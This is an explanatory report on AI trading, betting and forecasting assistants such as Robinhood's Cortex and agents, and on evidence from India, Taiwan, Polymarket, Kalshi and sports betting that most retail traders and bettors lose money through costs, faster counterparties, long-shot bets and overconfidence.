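# AI trading, betting and forecasting assistants where most users lose money

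## What the assistants do and what they promise

AI trading and betting assistants are programs that help *retail users*, private individuals trading or betting with their own money, decide what to buy, sell or bet on. They are built on models like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and stockbrokers, cryptocurrency exchanges, sportsbooks and small software firms sell them. A simple one explains why a share price fell. A more capable one suggests a trade or puts together a bet, and since the spring of 2026 several American brokers have also let customers delegate placing the order to software. Here an *assistant* means any such program, and an *agent* is an assistant that can place orders itself, whether or not the user approves each one.

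Many of these assistants are for frequent trading in shares and options, leveraged products, sports betting and prediction markets, where most retail users lose money. This raises the questions of whether the assistants make their users better off or mainly more active, and what the sellers should owe those users. An accurate, cheap and pleasant assistant could still leave people poorer if it led them to place more losing trades. It could also save them money, for instance by showing them what their trading costs.

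### Basic terms

Trading costs money even when the broker charges no commission. The *bid-ask spread* is the gap between the price at which dealers buy and the higher price at which they sell. If they buy a share at $10.00 and sell it at $10.02, a customer who buys one and immediately sells it loses two cents. *Payment for order flow* is money that a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders, perhaps 10 cents for an order of 100 shares. Bookmakers build their charge into the odds. The *house margin* is the share of money staked that a bookmaker expects to keep. If two teams are evenly matched and customers must stake $110 to win $100, one such bet on each team brings in $220. The bookmaker pays $210 to the winner and keeps $10, a margin of about 4.5%.

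*Leverage* means trading with more money than one has put up. A trader who adds $4,000 of borrowed money to $1,000 of savings can buy $5,000 of shares, and a 10% fall then costs $500, half the savings. A *contract for difference* (CFD), common in Britain and the rest of Europe, is a leveraged bet with a broker on the change in an asset's price. A £100 deposit might support a £2,000 position, so a 5% move the wrong way would lose the whole deposit. An *option* is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a certain date. A trader might pay $2 for the right to buy a share at $50 within the month, and if the price stays below $50, the trader loses the $2. An *event contract*, which people trade on prediction markets, pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Someone who buys one for 60 cents makes 40 cents if the event happens and loses the 60 cents if it doesn't.

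The passive alternative to these assistants is an *index fund*, which holds the shares in a market index. A fund with a 0.05% annual fee charges $5 a year on $10,000.

### From summaries to standing instructions

The American broker Robinhood, which has about 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*), offers assistants at every level. Its first was Cortex Digests, which provides short, plain-language summaries written by AI. In early 2026 it added the Cortex assistant, a chatbot inside the app for subscribers to Robinhood Gold, its $5-a-month membership. According to Robinhood's support page, customers can ask, for example, how their portfolio is doing today, what a dividend is, or which large companies have shares that are cheap relative to their earnings. Cortex can also fill in a simple order, but the customer has to review and submit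 it.

*Robinhood Cortex*, by three Robinhood engineers (Dubovitskiy, Wang and Wang, 2026), explains how the assistant works. In the first version, a routing program split each question among about ten specialised components for tasks such as account data, research and orders. The team later replaced these with a single strong model running in a loop. The model calls a tool (a small program that fetches a price, a balance or a list of options), reads the result and decides whether to call another. One filter screens the customer's question and a second screens each part of the answer before it appears.

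The engineers' worked example for Cortex is a customer who wants to find covered calls to sell and to know how much they would earn. Selling a covered call means selling someone else the right to buy shares one already owns at an agreed price. The seller collects a fee now and gives up any rise above that price. The engineers describe the goal of Cortex as taking the busy work out of investing, and the example fits, since looking through option prices by hand is tedious. But the customer gets back a short list of particular options to sell, which is closer to suggesting a trade than to explaining one.

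On May 27, 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced in *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* that customers could now have their own AI agents place orders. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs operate other software. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* has set-up steps for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and several others. The customer opens a separate account and moves money into it. The agent can then read positions, balances and order history across all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only from the separate one. It can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask first.

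The company's sample instructions vary widely in how much they leave the software to decide. One is to buy $100 of a stock every time its price drops 2% or more in a day. The user has made every decision in advance, and the agent only monitors the price and places the orders. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the choice of shares to the model.

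At launch, the agents could trade only shares. Finder, a comparison site that earns referral fees from some of the firms it lists, later found that they could also trade options and cryptocurrencies, but not futures, event contracts or options trades with several parts.

Connecting an outside agent takes some technical confidence. On September 29, 2026, *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (Robinhood, 2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the app instead. They name the agent, choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, fund the separate account and type what they want in ordinary English. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can switch this off at any time.

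The same announcement included Loops, which are standing instructions that the agent carries out repeatedly, such as checking the market every morning and trading if certain conditions hold, or looking for opportunities overnight. Robinhood marked Loops as "coming soon" in September and has done the same on its product page since. It is unclear how Loops will work with approvals. A customer who wants trades made while they sleep would presumably have to switch approval off.

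Robinhood also introduced Agent Apps, monthly subscriptions that give an agent extra data from outside companies. They cost from $5 for weather forecasts to $30 for a service that spots unusual options trading. The same evening, Robinhood announced plans for weekend share trading, perpetual futures (leveraged contracts with no expiry date) and contracts on companies' earnings figures.

### The promise and the small print

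Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, described the September products as "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms" (quant firms trade by mathematical models). A company vice president added that anyone not using Robinhood is at a disadvantage. Tenev told investors much the same about active traders in October, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the company's earnings call. Robinhood's page selling the agents is headlined *Put institutional power to work* and advertises Loops as "Your team that never sleeps".

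On the Cortex support page, by contrast, Robinhood tells customers that the assistant cannot recommend buying or selling and cannot predict prices, and adds in capital letters that Cortex is not an investment adviser. It goes further for agents, warning that customers may lose their entire investment, that the agent may misread instructions or act on outdated information, and that the customer assumes all the risk. Robinhood also states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents. That wording was written for third-party agents, but Robinhood uses it on the page where it sells agents that run inside its own app. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be giving advice.

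These statements don't quite contradict each other, because the support page is about Cortex, the hedge-fund line was about agents, and Tenev promised tools, not profits. Still, a customer can find both products in the same app, and the hedge-fund line would have little appeal for a trader who did not expect the tools to make money. Neither the May announcement nor the product page gives performance figures for customers' agents.

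### How many people use the agents

Robinhood does publish how much people use them. By late September, over 150,000 customers, about 0.5% of the total, had opened accounts for agents. Finder gives a later company figure of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. According to 金融界, Tenev said on the October call that these accounts held more than $250 million, which is less than 0.1% of all customer assets at the broker.

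These calculations are rough because the figures come from slightly different dates. $250 million across 200,000 customers is an average of $1,250 each. For an account of that size, a single $10-a-month Agent App costs nearly 10% of the balance every year. Within about half a year of launch, customers had made $1.6 billion in trades, more than six times the money in the accounts. That suggests heavy trading but may overstate it, because the $1.6 billion is "notional" volume, which can count an option at the value of the shares behind it instead of the much smaller price paid for it. These customers may also have traded just as heavily before they opened the accounts.

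Robinhood announced in September that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. A tool use is any request from an agent to the broker's system, such as for a price, a balance, a list of options or, occasionally, an order. Roberts described this as agents "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, which readers will take to mean trades. The figure can't mean that, because 30 million trades of just $53 each would total $1.6 billion in one day, the entire volume that Finder gives for the product. It is better evidence that agents constantly look things up, at roughly 200 requests per account per day, than that they constantly trade.

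### Rival brokers and betting tools

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) dates the start of the trend to March 31, when the broker Public began rolling out its own agents, ahead of Robinhood. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on June 11 with Coinbase for Agents, and the finance company SoFi launched Composer in late June. Composer runs strategies that the user has set out and reviewed in advance, so it leaves less to a model's judgement. Webull, another broker, lets customers connect outside agents that can trade futures and event contracts, which agents on Robinhood cannot yet do.

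Most sports betting assistants suggest bets but don't place them. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI that draws on reporting in Wired, describes a market for paid tips. Monster.bet charged $77 a month for MonsterGPT, a chatbot that gathers sports data from the web and passes on a prediction algorithm's picks. A subscriber would have to come out $924 ahead over a year of betting to cover the fee. Rithmm, from $30 a month, lets users build prediction models without writing code, with a focus on bets about individual players.

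FanDuel's chatbot AceAI helps customers put together bets that pay only if several things happen, such as Argentina winning a match and Lionel Messi scoring in it. FanDuel is a sportsbook, so customers place these bets against the company itself, which pays them if they win.

Agents that place bets are rarer, partly because AI programs have limited access to bank accounts and payment services. The start-up Sire gets around this with a cryptocurrency wallet. Its agents can bet during a match, for example that one ace in tennis will be followed by another. Customers buy shares in the pooled bets. The blockchain company Zilliqa dropped its horse-racing agent because the agent, the wallets and the betting sites could not synchronize quickly enough, and a product called WagerGPT failed because of inflated promises.

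### Who asks AI about money, and what they believe

Many people skip the specialized products and ask a general chatbot. *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), from the consultancy EY, reports that 49% of more than 18,000 people surveyed in 23 countries had used AI for savings or investment decisions in the past six months. HSBC's *The Trust Threshold* (2026) reports that 73% of about 10,000 affluent people polled by Ipsos in ten markets used AI for finance and investment, but only 12% called it the most influential factor in their last investment decision. "Use" in these surveys probably includes asking a chatbot once what a bond is. The figures also cover saving and investing in general, so they are a poor guide to how many people use AI to trade options or bet on sport.

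The best evidence on what users believe is *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a survey published in August 2026 by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It covered 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five had used AI for help with investing. More of them trusted AI tools (56%) than television and radio (47%), the press (46%) or social media influencers (29%).

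Many respondents were mistaken about their protection: 44% believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they could get compensation through Britain's official schemes if AI advice went wrong. Another question found that 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based on AI output alone. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check the sources it refers to. These respondents were therefore not simply naive about the technology, since more of them understood that AI might be wrong than understood that they would bear the loss.

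The sample is small and young, and the FCA recruited it through an online survey platform. Even if the respondents were a random draw, each percentage could be off by about four points. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's rules, so someone who asks ChatGPT which shares to buy has no protection under them. But the FCA adds that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside the rules. A respondent who had such a tool in mind and expected some protection may therefore have answered more accurately than the survey results suggest.

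## Why most users lose

Most active traders and bettors lost money long before AI assistants existed. Trading costs money, the firms on the other side of a trade often know more or act faster, and many people pay too much for long shots. Overconfidence makes these losses worse by leading people to trade more.

"Losing" can mean earning less than the market or ending up with less money than before. A share trader who makes 11% in a year when the market makes 18% has lost only in the first sense, because an index fund would have made more. Studies of share trading mostly measure this shortfall, while studies of betting and of derivatives (options, futures and other contracts whose value depends on another asset) mostly count the people who ended up with less money.

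### The arithmetic of costs

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe argued that active stock investors as a group must earn less than index funds after costs. Index funds hold every stock in proportion to its total value, so before costs they earn the market's return. Active investors hold the remaining shares, which together have the same proportions, so as a group they must also earn the market's return before costs. If the market rises 8%, the average actively invested dollar earns 8%, and anyone who earns 10% does so because someone else earns less. But active investors pay more in spreads, fees and commissions, so their average return after costs is lower.

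How far users' returns fall below the market's depends on how often they trade. Suppose someone has $10,000 and turns over the whole account 60 times a year. Each round trip (a purchase and the later sale) costs 0.3%, or $30, so the year's trading costs $1,800, or 18% of the account. If the market returns 8% that year, a trader of average skill loses about 10%. An index fund would have cost about $5. The 0.3% is only an illustration. Spreads are usually much smaller on the shares of very large companies and often much bigger on options.

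Bettors get no help from a rising market. A bettor who stakes $110 to win $100 has to win 110 of every 210 bets, or 52.4%, to break even. Someone who picks by coin flip and wins 50 of 100 bets loses $500, or about 4.5% of the total staked. Winning 55 would make $550, so a small amount of skill would be enough to make money. The bookmaker's margin also compounds when customers combine bets, as FanDuel's chatbot helps them do. If a bookmaker keeps 4.5% on each part and multiplies the odds together, a bet on four unrelated results has a margin of about 17%.

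Before fees, one trader's gain on an event contract is another's loss. If one person pays 60 cents for "yes" and another pays 40 cents for "no", the winner receives the combined $1, so any fee leaves the two with a loss overall. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that until April 2025 Kalshi, an American exchange that dominates prediction markets together with Polymarket, charged people who accepted someone else's offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. The fee was a larger share of the price on cheaper contracts, at 0.7% for a 90-cent contract, 3.5% for a 50-cent contract and 6.3% for a 10-cent contract.

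*Kalshi's Favorite Lie*, by How Gambling Works, applies the same fee to a coin flip. A customer who buys 100 contracts at 50 cents risks $51.75 to win $48.25, for an expected loss of about 3.4%. That is somewhat less than the bookmaker's 4.5%, but the customer also pays a spread. Bürgi and colleagues cite a Kalshi market on American inflation where, on one day in May 2025, "yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72 cents. Buying both would have cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1.

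Costs also increase the share of people who lose, and the effect grows with the number of bets. If bettors stake $110 to win $100 and have a 50% chance of winning each bet, 62% of them are behind after 10 bets, 69% after 100, and about 93% after 1,000. So a six-week study will tend to find a smaller share of losers than a three-year study of the same market.

### Who is on the other side

Sharpe's argument is about the average dollar and doesn't show whether retail users do better or worse than professionals, but in most of the records retail users do worse.

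India has unusually complete data on trading losses. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026), a study by two officials of SEBI, the country's markets regulator, covers everyone who traded futures and options on shares and share indices. In the year to March 2026, individuals lost about $8.2 billion before costs (at roughly 88 rupees to the dollar). Firms trading with their own money made about $5.1 billion, three-quarters of which went to ten firms, and foreign investors made about $1.6 billion. Nearly all the profits of both groups went to companies that used trading algorithms.

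Individual traders in India lost about $10.4 billion after costs, according to brokers' records covering about 90% of them. Transaction costs made up just over a quarter of that loss, so most of the money went to better traders.

Trading costs made up a much larger share of losses in Taiwan's stock market in the late 1990s. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (2009), by Brad Barber, Yi-Tsung Lee and colleagues, used records of every trade there and found that commissions and taxes accounted for about two-thirds of what individuals lost. Cheaper trading would have greatly reduced Taiwanese investors' losses, but it would help Indian options traders much less.

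Automation alone doesn't seem to make individual traders profitable. India's exchanges flag anyone who has placed at least one algorithmic order, and the individuals with that flag lost about $5.9 billion over two years, before costs. This is weak evidence, though, because the flag also covers people whose brokers automatically closed their positions at the end of the day, and it is hard to tell how many of the flagged individuals ran their own automated strategies.

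One difference between winners and losers is how they place orders. A *market order* trades immediately at the best available price. With a *limit order*, the trader sets a price and waits for someone to accept it. Barber, Lee and colleagues traced almost all of individuals' trading losses in Taiwan to orders that accepted other people's prices. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on Polymarket 20 years later, where successful traders post limit orders that turn out to be on the right side and unsuccessful traders use market orders.

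The winners are often *market makers*, traders who continually offer both to buy and to sell. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) studies about 24 hours of trading in Polymarket contracts that pay out on whether the price of Bitcoin rises or falls in the next five minutes, covering 738,393 trades by 15,134 accounts. Market makers made $45,300 and retail accounts lost $66,700. The most persistent market makers made over 90% of their profit when the contracts paid out, because they were holding more of the winning side. This differs from the usual picture, in which market makers earn the spread by buying a little lower than they sell.

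Switching to limit orders won't necessarily fix the problem for a retail user, because an offer that sits on the exchange is most likely to be accepted when someone else has just learned that the price is wrong. Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), an interview with three of Akey's co-authors, notes that the biggest losers on Polymarket also act as market makers.

The finance professor Joshua Della Vedova found that retail traders on Polymarket picked the right outcome more often than bots did, but still lost tens of millions of dollars because they traded late and at bad prices. Silverman, Popper and Patino describe the finding in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis from April 2026. For example, a trader who pays 90 cents for contracts that pay out $1 85% of the time is usually right but loses an average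 of 5 cents per contract, while a bot that pays 40 cents for contracts that pay out 45% of the time is usually wrong but makes an average of 5 cents.

Accurate prices make it hard to win even against slower opponents. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses Kalshi's own records of trading on the 2024 American elections. Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based forecast of the presidential race, both nationally and in the seven battleground states. Anyone who traded on one of those forecasts would have lost money. Trading on a forecast would have made money only in a set of 24 House of Representatives races, but these attracted less than $250,000 in total, so there was probably little money to be made.

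Crane and Strumpf also found that people who made a single trade had the lowest returns, while those who made over 5,000 trades had the highest. This ranking depends heavily on the result of one election. Single-trade users put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, and if she had won, they would have looked like excellent forecasters. The heaviest traders accounted for 79% of all the money traded, and in the main contract they put 64% of their money on Donald Trump.

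### Long shots

Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, so bets on outsiders lose more per dollar than bets on favourites. Economists call this the *favourite–longshot bias*. Someone who pays 5 cents for a contract with a 2% chance of paying $1 loses 60% of their money on average, but the loss is easy to miss because it is only 3 cents per contract.

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. The pattern held for many subjects, though there were some signs that it was weakening.

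The same study gives an average return of about minus 20% across all contracts. That average gives each price equal weight, however little money changed hands, and about a third of the prices were 10 cents or less, so it doesn't mean that Kalshi's customers lost a fifth of the money they staked. Suppose one person buys "yes" for 5 cents and another buys "no" for 95 cents, and "yes" comes true 2% of the time. The first has an expected return of minus 60% and the second of about plus 3%. The average of the two is about minus 28%, even though all the money staked is paid out to one of them. A better guide to the cost of a typical trade is an analysis of Kalshi data cited by The American Prospect, in which people who accepted offers lost 1.12% per trade on average, and people who made the offers gained the same.

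*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar. But a few heavily traded events strongly influenced the 19.3-cent figure, and its margin of error includes zero.

The result also depends on how contracts are weighted. A question such as who will win an election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave each contract equal weight, the loss on long shots shrank to 6.3%, and when they weighted each event equally, long shots made a 4.1% profit. In sports, long shots were profitable under both of their main methods. So the bias is clear in Polymarket's political and cryptocurrency markets, but long shots don't always lose money. People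 who repeatedly bought long shots did no worse per dollar than occasional buyers.

Some options resemble long-shot bets. On its last day, an option whose agreed price is far from the market price costs little and usually expires worthless, but a small move in the market can multiply its value. In India, options on their last day made up 59% of all trading in index options in the year to March 2026. About 88% of individuals who traded options lost money, against 66% of those who traded futures. A taste for long shots could explain part of the gap, though Patankar and Rath did not test this, and many options traders sell long shots instead of buying them.

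### Records from shares, futures and CFDs

*Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), the classic study of ordinary share traders by Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, examined 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the fifth that traded most earned 11.4%. Even the most active households therefore made money on average. Before costs, active and inactive households did about equally well, so the gap came mostly from trading costs. Buying and then selling a share typically cost around 3% in commissions and another 1% in spread. American brokers have since dropped most commissions on shares, so each trade now reduces returns by less, and the 11.4% figure is not a forecast for today's customers.

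*Day traders*, who buy and sell within the same day, do much worse. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill* (2014), Barber, Lee and colleagues followed day traders in Taiwanese shares from 1992 to 2006 and concluded that fewer than 1% could reliably beat the market after costs. The 500 best performers in one year earned about 0.38% a day after costs the next year, which is too consistent to be luck.

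Patankar and Rath cite a 2020 study by Fernando Chague, Rodrigo De-Losso and Bruno Giovannetti of people in Brazil who began day trading share-index futures. Of those who kept at it for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, and only 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage. Persistence did not help, which is striking because one would expect losing traders to give up, leaving a group better than the average beginner.

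Indian traders don't seem to learn much from experience either. In the year to March 2026, 87.7% of individuals lost money after costs, and the rate was almost the same for newcomers as for people who had traded before. SEBI also found that about 90% of those who lost money two years running and kept trading lost again the next year, as Open Magazine's *SEBI F&O Loss Study Explained* reports. Before costs, 82.1% of individuals lost money, and costs turned small trading profits into losses for about 440,000 more.

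The loss rate of 87.7% was down from 90.9% the year before, but the number of traders also fell by a fifth, and most who left were small traders. Patankar and Rath warn that this change in who trades could lower the loss rate without anyone trading better.

Loss rates for CFDs, the leveraged bets with a broker, are also high. In 2018 the European Union's markets regulator reported that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money, with average losses between €1,600 and €29,000. Brokers in Europe must now publish their own loss rates, and Finance Magnates' *70% of Prediction Market Traders Are Capital Donors, Matching CFD Losses* puts the current range at 62–82%. In Australia, 68% of retail CFD investors lost money in the 2024 financial year. They lost more than A$458 million, of which only A$73 million was fees. These figures come from different countries, products and periods, so small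 differences between them mean little.

### How many people lose on Polymarket

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can count its winners and losers. Akey and colleagues analyzed 588 million trades worth $67 billion, made between November 2022 and March 2026. Of the 2.4 million users in their study, 68.8% lost money, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

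The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains, according to the paper's abstract. News reports often describe this group as the top 1% of all users, which understates how concentrated the gains were. If about 31% of 2.4 million users made a profit, the top 1% of them is only about 7,500 accounts, or 0.3% of all users. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the biggest winners. They also found that users who did well in one month were only slightly more likely to do well in the next, and that even this might not be due to skill.

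Silverman and colleagues at Bloomberg counted about two million *wallets* (accounts on the blockchain) that had been active since the start of 2025. Over 100,000 of them lost at least $1,000, nearly twice the number that gained at least $1,000. They classed a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 trades in total. Together, the bots made $131 million and all other wallets lost the same amount, an average of roughly $65 per wallet. Most bots also lost money, and the profits went mainly to 823 wallets that made over $100,000 each.

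Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 active accounts for six weeks in May and June 2026. About 56% lost money and 44% made some. The typical user made 46 trades, spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. Pew chose the accounts from recent trades on ten popular events, so the sample leans towards people who were already active. The short period probably also explains part of the gap between the 56% and the 68.8%, since losses take time to outweigh luck.

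Other counts are much higher. The blockchain researcher Andrey Sergeenkov found that 84% of 2.5 million wallets were losing money, according to The Defiant's *84% of Polymarket Traders Are Losing Money, New Research Finds* (2026). Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, gave a different 84% figure, the share of gains that went to the top 1% of users in an earlier version of the Akey paper. In that version, 70.8% of users lost money.

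Sergeenkov's figure and the 68.8% cover a similar number of wallets, so much of the difference must come from how each count defines a loss. One important choice is how to treat contracts that people still hold. If someone has spent $100 on contracts now worth $130, Akey and colleagues count the contracts at market value and put this person $30 ahead. A count that includes only money received from sales and payouts would show a $100 loss. CryptoNewz's *70% of Polymarket Traders Lost Money as Top 0.04% Captured Most Profits* explains that the research group DeFi Oasis counted this way and arrived at about 70%. Leaving out the value of open positions therefore doesn't necessarily raise the figure to 84% on its own.

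Fees and very small gains or losses also affect the share of users counted as losing. Almost half the wallets in Bloomberg's analysis had made or lost less than $10. Charging each of them an extra dollar could turn many small winners into small losers while barely changing the total amount lost. *Polymarket Users* (2026), the public dataset behind the Akey paper, includes five versions of each user's profit, two of which deduct half a cent per contract for the spread. Choices like these may also explain why the paper's co-authors told Investments & Wealth Review that about 40% of users make a profit, which doesn't fit with 68.8% losing.

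A clear majority of Polymarket accounts almost certainly lose money over the long run. The share is 60%, 70% or 84%, depending largely on the accounting method. One person can own several wallets, so none of these figures is exactly the share of people who lose money.

There are fewer good figures for sports betting, because bookmakers keep their customers' records private. FlowingData's *More people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) cites a Washington Post comparison that found Polymarket users lose at roughly the same rate as online sports bettors in British data from 2024. That would mean around seven in ten sports bettors lose money. Analysts at the bank Citizens suggested that customers lose proportionately more on Kalshi than on sports betting apps, but Kalshi rejected this.

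### How much they lose

The share of users who lose money doesn't show how much they lose. On Polymarket most people lose a few dollars, while the average Indian derivatives trader lost about $1,300 in a year.

| Market and period | Share who lost | Size of the loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian share and index derivatives, year to March 2026 | 87.7% | About $1,300 on average, across all individuals | Patankar and Rath |
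| Brazilian index futures, people who day traded for over 300 days | 97% | Not given | Chague and co-authors, cited by Patankar and Rath |
| CFDs in the EU, 2018 | 74–89% | €1,600 to €29,000 on average | EU regulator, cited by Patankar and Rath |
| CFDs in Europe, recent broker figures | 62–82% | Not given | Finance Magnates |
| Retail currency trading in the US, typical quarter | About 67% | Not given | US regulator, cited by Patankar and Rath |
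| Polymarket, November 2022 to March 2026 | 68.8% | Typically a few dollars | BeInCrypto; Slashdot |
| Polymarket, six weeks in 2026 | 56% | Typically under $2 | Pew Research Center |

In each market with detailed records, a small group bears most of the losses. Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* quotes the Washington Post's finding that a few thousand people accounted for most of the losses on Polymarket. In India, the 23% of losing traders who lost more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,100) in a year accounted for 90% of all losses. Only 1.1% of traders made more than 100,000 rupees over two years.

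Most people who lose a lot trade a lot. Patankar and Rath divided Indian traders into three groups by how much they traded in a year. The lightest traders lost about $30 on average, the middle group about $450 and the heaviest about $5,500. Their chances of losing money were almost the same, at 86%, 88% and 90%, but the heaviest group, a fifth of all traders, had 82% of the losses.

Heavy traders lost less for each rupee they traded. Based on the study's averages, the middle group lost about 1.8% of its turnover and the heaviest group about 0.4%. Part of this gap arises because turnover counts futures at the full value of the contract but options only at the price paid. The heaviest group still lost more in total, because its turnover was over 50 times that of the middle group. The data are descriptive, and people with more money to lose may also trade more, so the data don't prove that cutting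 someone's trading would cut their losses by the same proportion.

Pew found a similar pattern among accounts that made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. The typical account lost around $140, compared with less than $2 for users overall. A third of them lost over $1,000, but 27% gained that much. This group probably includes both professionals with profitable software and people betting far too much, and we can't tell them apart by the number of trades.

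### Good years and index funds

According to some reports, retail investors beat index funds in 2025. This could be true without contradicting Sharpe, since retail investors are only part of the market and can win in a given year if other active investors lose. It would be more surprising if they beat index funds after costs and over many years.

A claim of this kind also depends on who counts as a retail investor. The term includes people who bought shares in a few technology companies and left them alone. They hardly trade, and they can do very well in a year when technology shares rise, but they have also taken more risk. A portfolio that moves 1.3 times as much as the market gains about 23% when the market gains 18%, and loses 26% when the market falls 20%. Results from one good year aren't enough to tell whether a gain came from skill or from taking more risk.

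Indian futures traders show how misleading a good period can be. In the spring quarter of 2025, India's main share index rose 9% and individuals made about $230 million in futures after costs. In the first quarter of 2026, the index fell about 15% and they lost over $900 million. Over the two years to March 2026, they lost about $1.9 billion. Individuals mostly bet on rising prices, so anyone who looked only at the good quarters would have mistaken the effect of a rising market for skill. In options, they lost money in almost every quarter, whether the market rose or fell.

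Buying and holding diversified funds is not a losing domain, because companies earn profits that reach shareholders as dividends or higher share prices, so all investors can gain at once. A fund's value can still fall for years, and someone who has to sell at a bad time may lose a lot. But the fees are low, and investors don't have to overcome a house margin or outwit faster traders.

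## Why users expect to win

Some people trade or bet for fun and accept that they will probably lose. Many others expect to break even or make money, although the records show that most of them won't. The usual explanation is *overconfidence*, the belief that one's skill, rank or accuracy is greater than it is.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three mistakes that researchers had often treated as one. *Overestimation* means overrating one's own performance, like a student who gets three quiz questions right and believes he got five. *Overplacement* means overrating one's rank, like a student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her. *Overprecision* means being too sure that a belief is accurate. Researchers test for it by asking questions such as how long the Nile is and having people give a range they are 90%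 sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

Users who overestimate how often they win can mistake losing bets for profitable ones. A bettor who stakes $110 to win $100 and believes he wins 55% of the time expects to gain $5.50 per bet. If he actually wins half the time, he loses $5 per bet on average.

It also leads people to stake too much, which can ruin even a skilled bettor. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, someone who wins 55% of bets at these odds should stake 5.5% of their money each time, and someone who wins 60% should stake 16%. Suppose a bettor who wins 55% of the time believes they win 60%. After 55 wins and 45 losses, staking 16% would have turned $1,000 into about $690, while staking 5.5% would have turned it into about $1,150.

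Overplacement, or overrating one's rank among others, matters because every trade has someone on the other side. A buyer who thinks a share is cheap should wonder why the seller is willing to sell it. People who overrate their rank tend to assume the seller knows less than they do, so they trade when they should hold back.

Overprecision affects both the number of trades and their size. A trader who thinks a $50 share is worth $55 will see it as mispriced if he is sure his estimate is within $2, but will usually leave it alone if he thinks he could be off by $15. Leverage increases the potential losses. A CFD trader may lose his whole deposit if the price moves 5% against him. If he puts the chance of that at one in 50 when it is really one in five, he will take far too large a position.

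People rarely make all three mistakes at once. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they do the reverse. Their explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about other people's, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected to get five questions right and got two might guess three for themselves and four for everyone else.

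Beating the market is hard, so this theory suggests the average person would overestimate their returns but not how they compare with others. But trading is voluntary, and people who think they are better than others are more likely to open an account, so active traders may well overestimate both.

### Men, women and trading costs

In *Boys will be Boys* (2001), Barber and Odean tested whether overconfident people trade too much. They had no measure of each investor's confidence, so they compared men with women, because psychologists had found men to be more overconfident in areas such as finance. In records of over 35,000 households at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1997, men traded 45% more than women. Trading reduced men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72.

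The gap between men and women was wider among single people. According to UC Davis' *Overconfidence Defrauds Investors, Study Finds*, a summary of the working paper, single men traded 67% more than single women and earned 2.3% less a year after adjusting for risk. For married people, the difference in returns was 1.2%. The smaller gap could mean that couples influence each other's decisions, though single and married investors also differ in other ways.

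The study is good evidence that trading was expensive for both sexes and that men traded more, but it is weaker evidence about why they did. Men may simply enjoy trading more. They also bought riskier shares and were more likely to report good or extensive investment experience (62.5% against 47.8%), which could reflect either real experience or a higher opinion of themselves. Even if overconfidence explains the whole gap, we can't tell from the trading records which of the three kinds was responsible.

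### Bettors who expected to break even

Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) compared bettors' expectations with their results more directly in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*. They recruited frequent American sports bettors through social media adverts and had them link their sportsbook accounts to the study. In surveys in the spring of 2024, they asked participants how much they expected to gain or lose for every $100 they bet over the next 30 days. On average, the 444 people in the final sample predicted that they would break even, but they lost $7.50 per $100 bet.

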